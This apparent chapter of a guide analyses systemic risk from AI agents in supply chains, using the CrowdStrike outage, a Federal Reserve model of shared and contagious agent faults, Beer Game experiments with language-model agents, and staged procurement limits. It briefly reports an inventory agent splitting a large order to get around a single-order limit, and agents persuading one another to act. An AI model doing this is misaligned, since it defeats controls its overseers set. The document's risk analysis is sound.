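On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. According to the company's analysis, the software tried to read a twenty-first input value when it had received only twenty, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows.

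No computer passed the crash to another, so R for the crashes was zero, but disruption still spread. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews had fallen too far behind to catch up. An assessor who counted only crashed computers would have missed those cancellations. If the assessor had instead taken them as evidence of a high R between computers, they might have recommended cutting links that had carried no crashes.

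Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others stayed broken until somebody restarted them by hand. A bad update to an AI model might take longer to find, because a crashed computer is hard to overlook, while a procurement agent that has begun to misread drawings keeps placing orders.

### The model by Nagaraj and Lee

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses one mathematical framework to analyze both failures that share a cause and failures that spread. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. It focuses mainly on finance but applies the same results to agents that write software and agents that decide which patients need care first.

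They begin with many agents that run on one model. In their numerical example, a shared shock happens with probability 3% and adds 1 unit of harm to every agent, while each agent's own faults add 0.15 on average. The average harm is therefore 0.18. With thousands of agents, the separate faults average out, so they contribute almost exactly 0.15 per agent every time. The shared shock doesn't average out. Among the worst 5% of periods, three in five include the shock, so the average harm in those periods is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In general, it is

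Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

where M is the size of the shock, p its probability, 1 − τ the share of worst periods considered and μ the average harm from separate faults. The formula holds when p is no greater than 1 − τ. The number of agents doesn't appear in it, so adding more of them can't bring the 0.75 down. Without the shared shock, harm in the worst periods would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

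Nagaraj and Lee then let faults spread. They connect agents at random, with an average of c links each, and assume that a fault crosses each link with probability q. The product cq plays the same role as R. When it is above 1, a fault that doesn't die out early reaches a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−cqS).

An agent escapes the fault only if no faulty neighbour passes it on. It would receive the fault cqS times on average, so under the Poisson distribution the chance of never receiving it is e^(−cqS). S is 31% when cq = 1.2 and 80% when cq = 2.

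Separating the agents into groups with no links between them limits this spread. With four equal groups and cq still at 2 inside each, a fault that starts in one group reaches at most about 20% of all the agents. That limit applies to each starting fault, so an attacker who started one in every group could still reach 80%. A bad update to the shared model would also hit all four groups without crossing a link. To reduce that risk, the owners would have to run some of the agents on models that don't fail together.

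Separation can also miss a route, because agents that share no files or passwords may still send each other messages, and a faulty agent can persuade another to act. Suppose a faulty agent can pass the fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. If agents that caught the fault by either route can pass it on by both, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents even though the technical links alone looked safe. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, Nagaraj and Lee show that the larger number, 0.8, determines whether faults grow, so they would die out. An assessor who doesn't know which case applies should use the sum, because it gives the earlier warning.

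The final step concerns actions that nobody can undo. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, each agent has a 50% chance of taking such an action during a shared shock and a 1% chance otherwise. With the same 3% shock and the harm of one such action set at 1, the average harm in the worst 5% of periods is

0.01 + 0.49 × g × (1 − c) × 0.6,

where g is the share of agents exposed to the shock and c (no longer the number of links) is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. The result is about 0.30 if every agent is exposed and there is no prevention. Halving the exposed share or setting prevention at one half lowers it to about 0.16. Later detection isn't in the formula because it happens after the harm. If 100 procurement agents each send an irrevocable payment at nine o'clock, an alarm at ten past nine recovers none of the money.

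This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, but many real checks can. A rule that holds every payment above $50,000 until a person signs counts as prevention here, even if the company calls it monitoring. Detection also helps limit spread, since finding the first wrong order may stop the next fifty. Nagaraj and Lee accept that detection works well on harm that people can reverse. The pump maker's practical task is to list which actions become irreversible and when, such as a payment once the bank sends it or a casting once the foundry pours the metal, and to put a check before each of those moments.

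Even reviewers who can block actions may let too many harmful ones through. In a simulation earlier in the monograph, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined but could examine only a limited number at a time. About 660 of every million sessions still included an irreversible catastrophe, however much the simulated firm spent on reversing harm. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw on four systems of regulation to argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, so regulation has to become more active.

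Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters for illustration and describe the figures as "existence proofs of structure", not forecasts. The contagion formula assumes a very large number of agents linked at random, whereas real supply networks have a few firms with thousands of customers and many with only two or three. Nagaraj and Lee say the main obstacle is estimating the chance of a shared shock and the rate of spread, because a company may have seen one such event or none. For wealth management, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) goes further by calibrating an index of shared exposure to losses and proposing a way to measure it without revealing private data. Neither work gives a value the pump maker could put in its table.

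### Measuring the entries

The pump maker can estimate the entries inside the company from its own records. If it traces 200 design faults and finds that they directly caused 120 faulty procurement decisions, the entry is 0.6. If it has only 20 design faults that caused 12 such decisions, the estimate is still 0.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

Each entry in the table must count only direct consequences. In the table, one design fault directly causes 0.1 logistics faults, but it eventually leads to an expected 0.63, mostly through procurement. If the company filled the whole table with eventual totals, the eigenvalue would be about 1.7 instead of 0.63, and faults that were dying out would appear to be growing.

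The company can't see other firms' records, but economists have measured how losses pass between firms. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho et al., 2021) used a database of which firms traded with each other to study the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011. Sales growth was about 3.6 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area than for similar firms without one, and about 2.9 points lower for firms with a customer there. The losses also reached firms further along the chain. The paper estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points, although the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of the country's output.

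To turn such a result into an entry, an assessor also needs the supplier's loss. If the suppliers' sales growth had fallen by 36 points (a number chosen to make the division easy), the entry from supplier to customer would be 0.1. A supplier with 20 customers of its own size would then cause them combined losses equal to twice its own.

The earthquake is especially useful because it hit some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to how they were run. In ordinary years, a supplier and its customer may both lose sales because demand has fallen, which doesn't show that losses spread from one to the other. But these entries measure lost sales, not faulty decisions. A firm knows at once when its supplier has been flooded, but it may not know that it has received six hundred wrong seals until it opens the boxes.

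*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem et al., 2022) mapped trade between about 90,000 Hungarian companies from value-added tax records and simulated the failure of each company in turn. For 99.8% of the companies, the failure affected less than 1% of the country's output. For 0.035%, or about 32 companies, it affected roughly 23%. An average for the whole network would therefore be a poor guide to either group. Size didn't explain which companies were in the second group, since some mattered because of their place in the network.

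These simulated losses depend on assumptions about which inputs a firm can't do without, because tax records show who paid whom but not what would happen if the goods stopped coming. In a later simulation of the pandemic's effects, Diem and colleagues found that industry averages could understate the loss by up to 37% compared with data on individual firms. Two pump makers in the same industry, for example, may share no suppliers. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore look for the few foundries that many firms depend on before refining the industry average.

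### What stock, substitutes and review do

Stock lowers an entry until the stock runs out. If the pump maker has three weeks of seals and can replace a wrong order in two, the mistake doesn't delay any pumps. If finding the mistake takes another two weeks, production stops for a week. An entry estimated only from short faults would be near zero, which is too low for faults that outlast the stock.

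A failure also spreads further when the affected firms have few substitutes for what they buy. Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat found that when a natural disaster hit an American firm's supplier, the firm lost more sales if the supplier made specialised goods. After the Japanese earthquake, the American affiliates of Japanese companies had almost no substitutes for the parts they imported. Christoph Boehm and colleagues found that the affiliates' output fell roughly one-for-one with their imports, which is what the weak-link formula gives when the elasticity of substitution is close to zero. A second foundry helps much less in a common-cause failure, because every other customer of the first foundry may turn to the second in the same week.

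Human review multiplies an entry by the share of faults the reviewer misses. If a buyer checks everything that reaches the procurement agent and catches half of the faults, the two entries in the procurement column fall from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2. The eigenvalue then falls from 0.63 to 0.46, and the total for a design fault falls from 2.9 to 1.8. This assumes that the buyer reads the drawings, since approving everything would leave the matrix unchanged.

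### Why calm periods can mislead

Stock, spare suppliers and attentive buyers are most plentiful when little is going wrong. Suppose a port closes and the pump maker has to replace 500 orders in one day. The buyer can check only 100 of them, so she catches 10% of the faults instead of 50%. If haste also doubles every entry the matrix would have without her checks, the eigenvalue is about 1.19, compared with 0.92 if she could still catch half. Faults can now grow, even though the company's agents and written rules have not changed.

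In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the same stress that activates more dangerous actions also weakens the controls. In one simulation, multiplying the average chance, severity and reach of a harmful action gave an expected loss of $838 per episode. The actual average loss was $1,775, because all three tended to be high at the same time. Those amounts depend on parameters Nagaraj and Lee chose, but the same error could appear in any estimate that multiplies separately measured averages.

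A related weakness of benchmarks is that models usually answer each question from a fresh start, whereas agents in a market change the prices they then react to. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes this point about financial markets, where agents with similar errors can repeatedly push the market in the same direction.

Stress may create a common cause of failure even where agents share no model. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each agent partly copies what the others do, and copies more when conditions are bad. Although every agent's own faults are independent, the average harm per agent is 0.167 in calm periods and 0.375 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Harm averages 0.292 in the worst 5% of periods, compared with 0.173 overall, and adding agents doesn't reduce the worst-period average.

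It is not known whether agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals in the same task. This is reassuring about calm conditions, but agents told to maximise profit did begin to follow the crowd when it was profitable, so the instructions matter. Nobody has yet tested whether agents copy more under stress.

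The pump maker could test its own agents by planting the same faults in two simulated weeks, an ordinary one and one with five times as many orders, no spare seals and the same number of buyers. It should keep the two weeks' matrices separate, because an average can hide the days when faults can grow. For example, if the eigenvalue is 0.63 on 19 days out of 20 and 1.25 on the other, the average is 0.66, which looks safe.

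## Simulating a supply chain run by agents

The spread matrix represents problems as separate faults. In a supply chain, problems can also build up without any firm making a mistake, because each firm is responding sensibly to orders that reach it late. A simulation can show this, and an assessor can repeat the same simulated year hundreds of times without damaging real goods.

### The Beer Game

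The standard simulation is the Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s and is still common in management courses. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. In one version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a customer is still waiting for costs $1. The players try to minimise the total cost for the whole chain, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

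This one change is enough to produce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the chain. Suppose every firm averages the last four weeks' orders and tries to have twice that average in stock or on the way. When customers start buying eight cases a week instead of four, the retailer's average rises from 4 to 5, so its target rises from 8 to 10. It orders eight cases to replace the ones it sold and two more to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 10 and applies the same rule. The table leaves out the delays between firms, which would shift each row to later weeks.

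| Cases ordered per week by | Before the change | First four weeks | Next four weeks | Four weeks after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Distributor | 4 | 17.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 4 | 24.25 | −2.75 | 10.75 |

The factory brews 24 cases a week for customers who never buy more than eight. A month later the rule gives a negative number, so the factory would stop brewing. People often do worse than this rule because they forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, and order it again.

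### How much one firm adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much a single firm contributes. The retailer forecasts demand with the average of the last p periods and sets its target at L times that average. Each order replaces the latest demand and adds the change in the target, so

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods before that.

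If demands in different periods are uncorrelated, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

At L = 2 and p = 4, the result is 2.5. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same four researchers, L is the lead time plus one. The retailer orders at the end of period t and receives the goods at the start of period t + L, so L = 2 means one full period of waiting. Someone who mistook L for the delay itself and entered 1 would get only 1.6.

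The formula gives a minimum, because a retailer that also holds safety stock and keeps re-estimating how much it needs will add more variance. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) gets the same expression as an exact result by leaving out that re-estimation. Averaging over 12 periods instead of four lowers the factor from 2.5 to 1.4, but the retailer then takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand. A retailer that never changed its target would add no variance, but it would run short if demand rose permanently.

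If four firms in a row follow the rule with L = 2 and p = 4, the variance of their orders is 2.5, 7.4, 24 and 83 times that of customer demand. If each firm multiplied the variance by 2.5, the fourth figure would be only 39. It is higher because a firm's large orders tend to be followed by small ones four periods later, and the next firm's rule amplifies that pattern. The calculation allows negative orders, as Chen and colleagues do, so 83 is probably too high for a real factory.

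### Agents in place of students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four positions to language models and ran each set-up 30 times. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 teams. The table gives average costs over 20 weeks.

| Model | No help | Told current customer demand | Spending limit | Both |
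|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The student teams averaged 3,207, so Qwen with both kinds of help cut costs by 80%. It is unclear which Qwen model achieved this. The paper's text lists Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

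The average also makes most of the student teams look worse than they were. It covers 11 teams, whose costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, and four teams with high costs pull it up. The median team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick did without help. Without help, Qwen still did better than all but one of the teams, and with help it did better than all 11. Students may not be typical of supply chain managers, but Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the two groups got comparable results.

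All of these models are now old. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, and even GPT-5 mini dates from August 2025. The earlier generation could be very bad at the game. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and moving from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%, so a company can expect its results to go out of date quickly.

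### Different orders from the same demand

Costs differed widely between runs, although every run had the same demand and instructions. Over 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Its standard deviation was 45% of the average, compared with 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen-3 4B.

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". It refers to differences between runs in the same week, which increase over time and further up the chain, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to swings from week to week within one run. In an invented example, the retailer might order 7 to 9 cases in week 15, depending on the run, while the factory brews anywhere from 0 to 60. The pattern remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

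A simplified model of the chain helps to explain this. Suppose an agent happens to set its target one case too high. It orders one case too many this week and one too few the next, so random errors in the target with variance s² add 2s² to the variance of its orders. The next firm treats those orders as demand, multiplies their variance by at least some factor G, and adds 2s² of its own. After four firms the variance is at least

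2s²(1 + G + G² + G³).

If each firm aims for two weeks' stock and gives the latest order a weight of 0.3 in its forecast, G is about 2.6 and the factory's variance is at least 57s². With very smooth forecasts, G is close to 1, but the variance is still about 8s². Smoother forecasts can therefore remove almost all the amplification of customer demand but still leave considerable noise from the agents themselves.

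Long and colleagues tried a common remedy for random answers, which is to ask the model many times and use the most frequent answer. They collected 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the runs still differed substantially. They attribute this to the agents overreacting to shortages and neglecting beer already on the way, so that more answers repeat the same bad reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because a purely systematic mistake would be the same in all 30 runs. Some randomness must have remained in the most frequent answers, perhaps because several order sizes were almost equally common, and the chain then amplified it.

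### What made the agents steadier

Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs for all four models in the table, by between 7% and 38%. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models had higher costs with it than with current demand alone. Data on inventory and goods in transit, which usually help people, did little for the agents and often made the bullwhip worse.

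The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Asking the agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of "total costs", cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. In Long and colleagues' results, the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, and lowered them by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A company that changes its agents' instructions should therefore repeat its tests.

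Spending limits and further training did most to prevent very expensive runs. The next table shows their effect on Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks.

| Set-up | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The limit capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. It takes little work to add and works on models that a company can't retrain. But the experimenters knew total demand in advance, whereas the pump maker would have to guess. If it guesses too high, the limit won't stop a panic, and if it guesses too low, the agent can't respond when customers really want more pumps.

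During training, the model played batches of simulated games with random demand. Training compared costs within each batch and made the decisions from the lower-cost games more likely. The four positions shared one model during training, and each firm then ran it on its own local information. When each position had a separate model trained on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

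The training that worked best scored each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from pooling experience in one model, rather than from using the whole chain's costs, which Long and colleagues stress. If so, independent firms could get much of the benefit by buying the same trained model, though this would give them a common cause of failure.

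### Whether agents can stand in for people

If the pump maker simulates the agents it plans to deploy, it doesn't matter whether they behave like people. But some of its suppliers will still have human buyers, and if a language model plays those buyers too, it does need to behave like them.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by having DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 play 20-week Beer Games, 32 times for each set-up. Demand was random, between 0 and 8 cases. The agents reproduced the bullwhip effect and, like people, gave too little weight to goods already on order. But the mean variance of their orders was between 29 and 58, far below the 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of human players.

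The medians are much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people. A typical chain of agents was nearly as unsteady as a typical human chain, and the large difference in means comes from a few human chains with enormous orders. Long and colleagues saw a similar extreme among their students, where the team they left out of the average had costs of 208,920, about 65 times the average of the others. A simulation that uses agents in place of human buyers could therefore get ordinary weeks roughly right but fail to reproduce the disasters.

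These results are consistent with the finding that agents are unreliable, because agents can be steadier than people and still too erratic to run a supply chain unsupervised. Long and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same agents, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared agents with people. The costs of the 11 student teams had a standard deviation of about 93% of their average, well above that of any agent.

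The two experiments' results on sharing inventory data seem to conflict. Sharing reduced swings in orders for all four of the models Jiang and colleagues tested. They gave their agents random demand with no lasting change and measured variance, while Long and colleagues suddenly doubled demand and mainly measured cost. The models and instructions also differed, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

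Jiang and colleagues also found that giving a stronger model to just one firm, whether the wholesaler, distributor or factory, lowered that firm's costs but raised the chain's total. The stronger agent was better at using the same distorted information to serve its own firm's interests. A supplier that cuts its costs with a new agent may therefore be raising costs for the others. Total costs were lowest when all four firms had the stronger model and shared their inventory data.

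An earlier study, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), compared 11 models with people on a wider range of tasks. The models, all now old, received the same instructions as human participants in nine published experiments on business decisions. They often reproduced the direction of an effect, but their answers clustered on a few values, while people's were more spread out. In the Beer Game, this difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B's results and people's.

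Sharing inventory data significantly steadied orders for only two of the 11 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, which explains part of their disagreement with Jiang and colleagues. Only one of Jiang and colleagues' four models, DeepSeek-V3, would clearly have met that standard. DeepSeek-V3 failed in Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, but Jiang and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, which may explain the difference.

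Zhang and colleagues could make the answers more like people's by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. With the best settings, one model's gap from the human results shrank by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. But each experiment needed different settings, and high temperatures often produced unusable answers. Finding the right setting also requires the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. To represent its suppliers' buyers, the pump maker would do better to use their past orders, including the most unusual ones.

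### How many runs a rare disaster needs

Thirty runs are enough to compare average costs, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. The calculation behind the risk officer's 300 trials works for any number of independent runs. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 5% for f gives the highest collapse rate compatible with n collapse-free runs at 95% confidence. For 30 runs, that rate is 9.5%. A system that collapses one year in twenty would have about a 21% chance of completing 30 runs without a collapse.

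| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same figures. If one collapse occurs, the company needs about 4,700 runs in total, instead of 3,000, to rule out a rate of one in a thousand. It should choose the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the system seem safer than it is.

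The company also has to define a collapse before it runs the simulation. For the pump maker, it might be any year in which the agents order more castings than the company could pay for, or production stops for more than two weeks. Long and colleagues dropped one team's extreme result, which may be reasonable when estimating a typical cost, but a test for rare disasters should keep such results because it is meant to find them.

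A 25-week game with four agents takes 100 decisions, so 3,000 runs take 300,000. At an invented price of one cent per decision, this would cost $3,000, less than many single orders of castings. The runs should cover many patterns of demand, since 3,000 runs of one pattern show only how the agents handle that pattern.

The company needs fewer runs if it tests a known danger directly. Suppose a port closes in one year out of ten. If the company simulates 300 years with a closure and sees no collapse, the collapse rate in such years is probably below 1%, so closures probably add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall annual rate. The company still needs to simulate ordinary years to look for collapses that begin without any shock.

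### What to vary

| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Models | The same model at every firm, a different model at each, or one newer model among older ones |
| Share of agents | From none of the four firms to all of them, with real past orders for the human buyers |
| Shocks | A lasting rise in demand, a closed port, an order with an extra zero, or a bad update that reaches every agent at once |
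| Links between sectors | None, a trucking firm that also serves food companies, or a foundry that also supplies carmakers |

Three choices of model, five shares of agents, four shocks and three kinds of link make 180 combinations. Running each one 3,000 times would take 540,000 runs. The company could instead run each combination 30 times, rank them by the largest order that any firm placed, and then run the worst five another 3,000 times each, which needs only 20,400 runs in total. The final estimate should exclude the first 30 runs, because some combinations will have made the worst five by chance. The company should also retest a few combinations that produced only small orders, since 30 runs can easily miss a rare collapse.

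Firms won't all deploy agents at the same time, so mixed chains, with only one or two agents, may be the usual arrangement for years. The finding that one stronger agent can raise the chain's total cost suggests that a mixed chain could do worse than one with no agents, though nobody seems to have tested this with human buyers.

### What four firms in a line cannot show

The Beer Game gives each firm one customer and one supplier. A fault at the retailer can reach at most three other firms, so the game can't show whether faults would keep spreading through an industry.

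A simulated chain with only one firm at each stage can also overstate the swings in orders. Suppose a foundry has ten customers, and each one's monthly orders have a standard deviation of 10 castings. If the customers' orders vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 32, because many of the swings cancel out. If the customers all run the same model and react to the same news, their orders may rise and fall together, in which case the standard deviation of the total is 100. A simulation needs several customers per foundry to distinguish these cases.

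The game also leaves out prices and choice of supplier, though agents had both in Magentic Marketplace. The factory can brew any amount, so it never becomes a bottleneck. No firm designs a product, goes bankrupt or decides whether to buy an agent. If a chain of agents cut costs by 80% in the Beer Game, that would be almost no evidence for the consultant's claim that deployment will spread from pump makers to foundries and speed up deliveries.

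These features would make the simulation more realistic, but each requires more assumptions. The pump maker can check those assumptions against a disruption it has already been through. Suppose a port strike last year delayed castings for three weeks, and the foundry then received twice its usual orders for a month. A simulation that uses the buyers' actual ordering rules should produce a similar increase when the port closes. If simulated orders barely rise, the company should correct the simulation before adding any agents.

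## Trying agents out in stages and deciding when to stop

A simulation that reproduces last year's port strike may still be wrong about next year, when many of a foundry's customers could be using agents for the first time, so at some point the pump maker has to try its agents on real orders. The obvious way is a pilot in which the agents buy castings for six months and the company compares delivery times with those from the year before.

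### What a pilot in one firm misses

Suppose castings arrive a week sooner during the pilot. The agent may have done this by ordering first thing on Monday and taking furnace time that another pump maker would otherwise have had. In that case, the pilot measured the advantage of being the only firm with an agent. If all ten pump makers then deploy agents, ten sets of orders arrive on Monday morning and the furnace is no faster. The pilot also couldn't reveal a failure cascade, because no other firm had an agent that could spread a wrong order.

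Economists have found the same problem in the job market. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French programme that helped unemployed young graduates find work. After eight months, graduates offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than other eligible job seekers in areas with the programme. An ordinary trial would have reported that as the benefit. But graduates without help in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar graduates in areas where nobody got help. Subtracting this loss leaves a gain of about 0.4 points, so most of the apparent benefit may have been jobs that other graduates would have taken. The loss is uncertain, as it was significant only at the 10% level. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the number of jobs created was negligible compared with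 the programme's cost.

### Giving each region a different share of agents

The French researchers could see the losses because they used a randomised saturation design, which varies the share of people treated from group to group. *Job Placement and Displacement*, a set of slides by Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), describes how they sorted 235 local areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned areas to offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose who in each area got the offer.

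The same design could work for castings. Suppose 16 regions each have eight firms that buy castings from local foundries. Researchers randomly divide the regions into four groups of four, in which zero, two, four or six of each region's eight firms use agents to buy castings. The table gives invented results after a year, in average days late.

| Share of firms with agents | Delay for agent-run firms | Delay for human-run firms | Average for all firms |
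|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 11 | 9.25 |
| 50% | 7 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 75% | 11 | 20 | 13.25 |

At every level of adoption, firms with agents get their castings seven to nine days sooner than human-run firms, so each would call its own pilot a success. But the delay for human-run firms doubles as agents spread. At 75% adoption, even firms with agents wait longer than any firm did when none had them. No firm would want to give up its agent alone, because it would probably wait even longer.

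Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, call effects "diversionary" when treated people's gains come with losses for untreated people in the same group. Detecting this requires comparing human-run firms in regions with agents to human-run firms in regions without them. That comparison is impossible if every region has the same share of agents, because no region is left untouched, or if either all firms in a region use agents or none do, because no human-run firm is then exposed to its neighbours' agents.

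The trial could also test for a deployment cascade, because the researchers would leave foundries free to choose whether to buy agents. Suppose that, on average, one foundry deploys agents in each region where no buyers have them, and three do in each region where four buyers have them. The four buyers' deployments would then have caused two more, so R would be 0.5. A price cut by a model company would reach all 16 regions, so it wouldn't explain the difference. The trial would be considerably better than comparing foundries whose customers chose for themselves whether to deploy.

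### Few regions, shared foundries and wary rivals

Sixteen regions may not be enough. In Baird and colleagues' model, the standard error of the spillover on human-run firms is the square root of

(v/nC) × [nρ(1/f + 1/f₀) + (1 − ρ)(1/((1 − p)f) + 1/f₀)].

Here v is the variance of delays, C is the number of regions and n is the number of firms in each. Agents run a share p of the firms in a fraction f of the regions, and none of the firms in a fraction f₀. The correlation ρ measures how much firms in the same region have in common.

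Suppose delays have a standard deviation of 10 days and ρ is 0.3. At a 75% share, the standard error is 5.1 days, so the ten-day spillover in the table is only about twice its standard error. The one-day spillover at 25% would be undetectable. Increasing the number of firms in each region from eight to 80 would reduce the standard error only to 4.0 days, while doubling the number of regions from 16 to 32 would reduce it to 3.6. Using just two shares, 0% and 75%, with eight regions each, would also reduce it to 3.6, but the trial would miss the small overall benefit at 25%. Even with 235 areas, Crépon and colleagues couldn't show that the losses grew with the share of people treated, perhaps because the experiment lacked statistical power.

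With so few regions, the usual formulas for significance can also be unreliable. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe tests that work by shuffling labels. If agents had no effect on human-run firms, it wouldn't matter which four of eight regions were labelled 75% and which were labelled 0%. There are 70 ways to assign those labels, so the probability that the four regions with agents would have the four longest delays by chance is one in 70, or 1.4%. With only two regions of each kind, there are six ways, and the probability that the two with agents would have the longest delays by chance rises to 17%.

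The method can also test a limit chosen in advance, such as whether agents add more than five days to any human-run firm's delay. The researchers subtract five days from every human-run firm's delay in the 75% regions and shuffle again. If those regions still clearly have the longest delays, agents probably added more than five days to at least one firm's delay. Otherwise, the spillover may be small, or the trial may be too weak to detect it. Permission to expand shouldn't depend on getting a non-significant result, because the weakest trials would then be the easiest to pass.

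These calculations assume that regions don't affect one another, but if a foundry supplies two regions, orders from agents in one can delay castings in the other. If this raises the delay in regions without agents from 10 days to 14, the measured spillover falls from 10 days to 6, and the agents look less harmful than they are. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) cites evidence that saturation designs give inaccurate estimates when groups aren't isolated, and describes alternatives for markets with separate buyers and suppliers. Purchasing categories might work better than regions, since castings and electric motors come from different factories, but the categories would have to be similar enough to compare.

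Rivals also have reasons not to cooperate. A foundry won't want its competitors to know how full its furnace is, and a pump maker assigned to the human-run group may resent losing to a neighbour with an agent. To protect firms' information, an independent statistician could collect just order and delivery dates and publish regional averages. Keeping firms in their assigned groups is harder. In France, only about a third of those offered help enrolled. Researchers can still compare the groups fairly as assigned, but the measured effects will be smaller than if everyone had complied.

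### Raising the limits in steps

No single company can run such a trial, but the pump maker can limit the harm its own agents could do before anyone has the results. The staged testing that Reid and colleagues recommend might look like this for procurement (the limits are invented):

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Prepare orders, which buyers compare with their own | It sends nothing |
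| Approved orders | Send an order once a buyer agrees | A buyer reads each order |
| Small orders | Send orders below $2,000 to approved suppliers | 80 orders and $60,000 a day |
| Larger orders | Send orders up to $10,000, including to suppliers' agents | $200,000 a day, with a buyer's approval for anything the company can't cancel |

The daily totals matter because an agent can split a large order to get around the limit on single orders, as the inventory agent did in the earlier example. They also limit how fast an agent can order. The pump maker's agent sends about 55 small orders on a normal day, but without a daily total, it could send a month's worth in one morning if it malfunctioned. Under the limits in the table, a day's errors could cost at most $60,000 at list price, plus the cost of any work the wrong parts delay.

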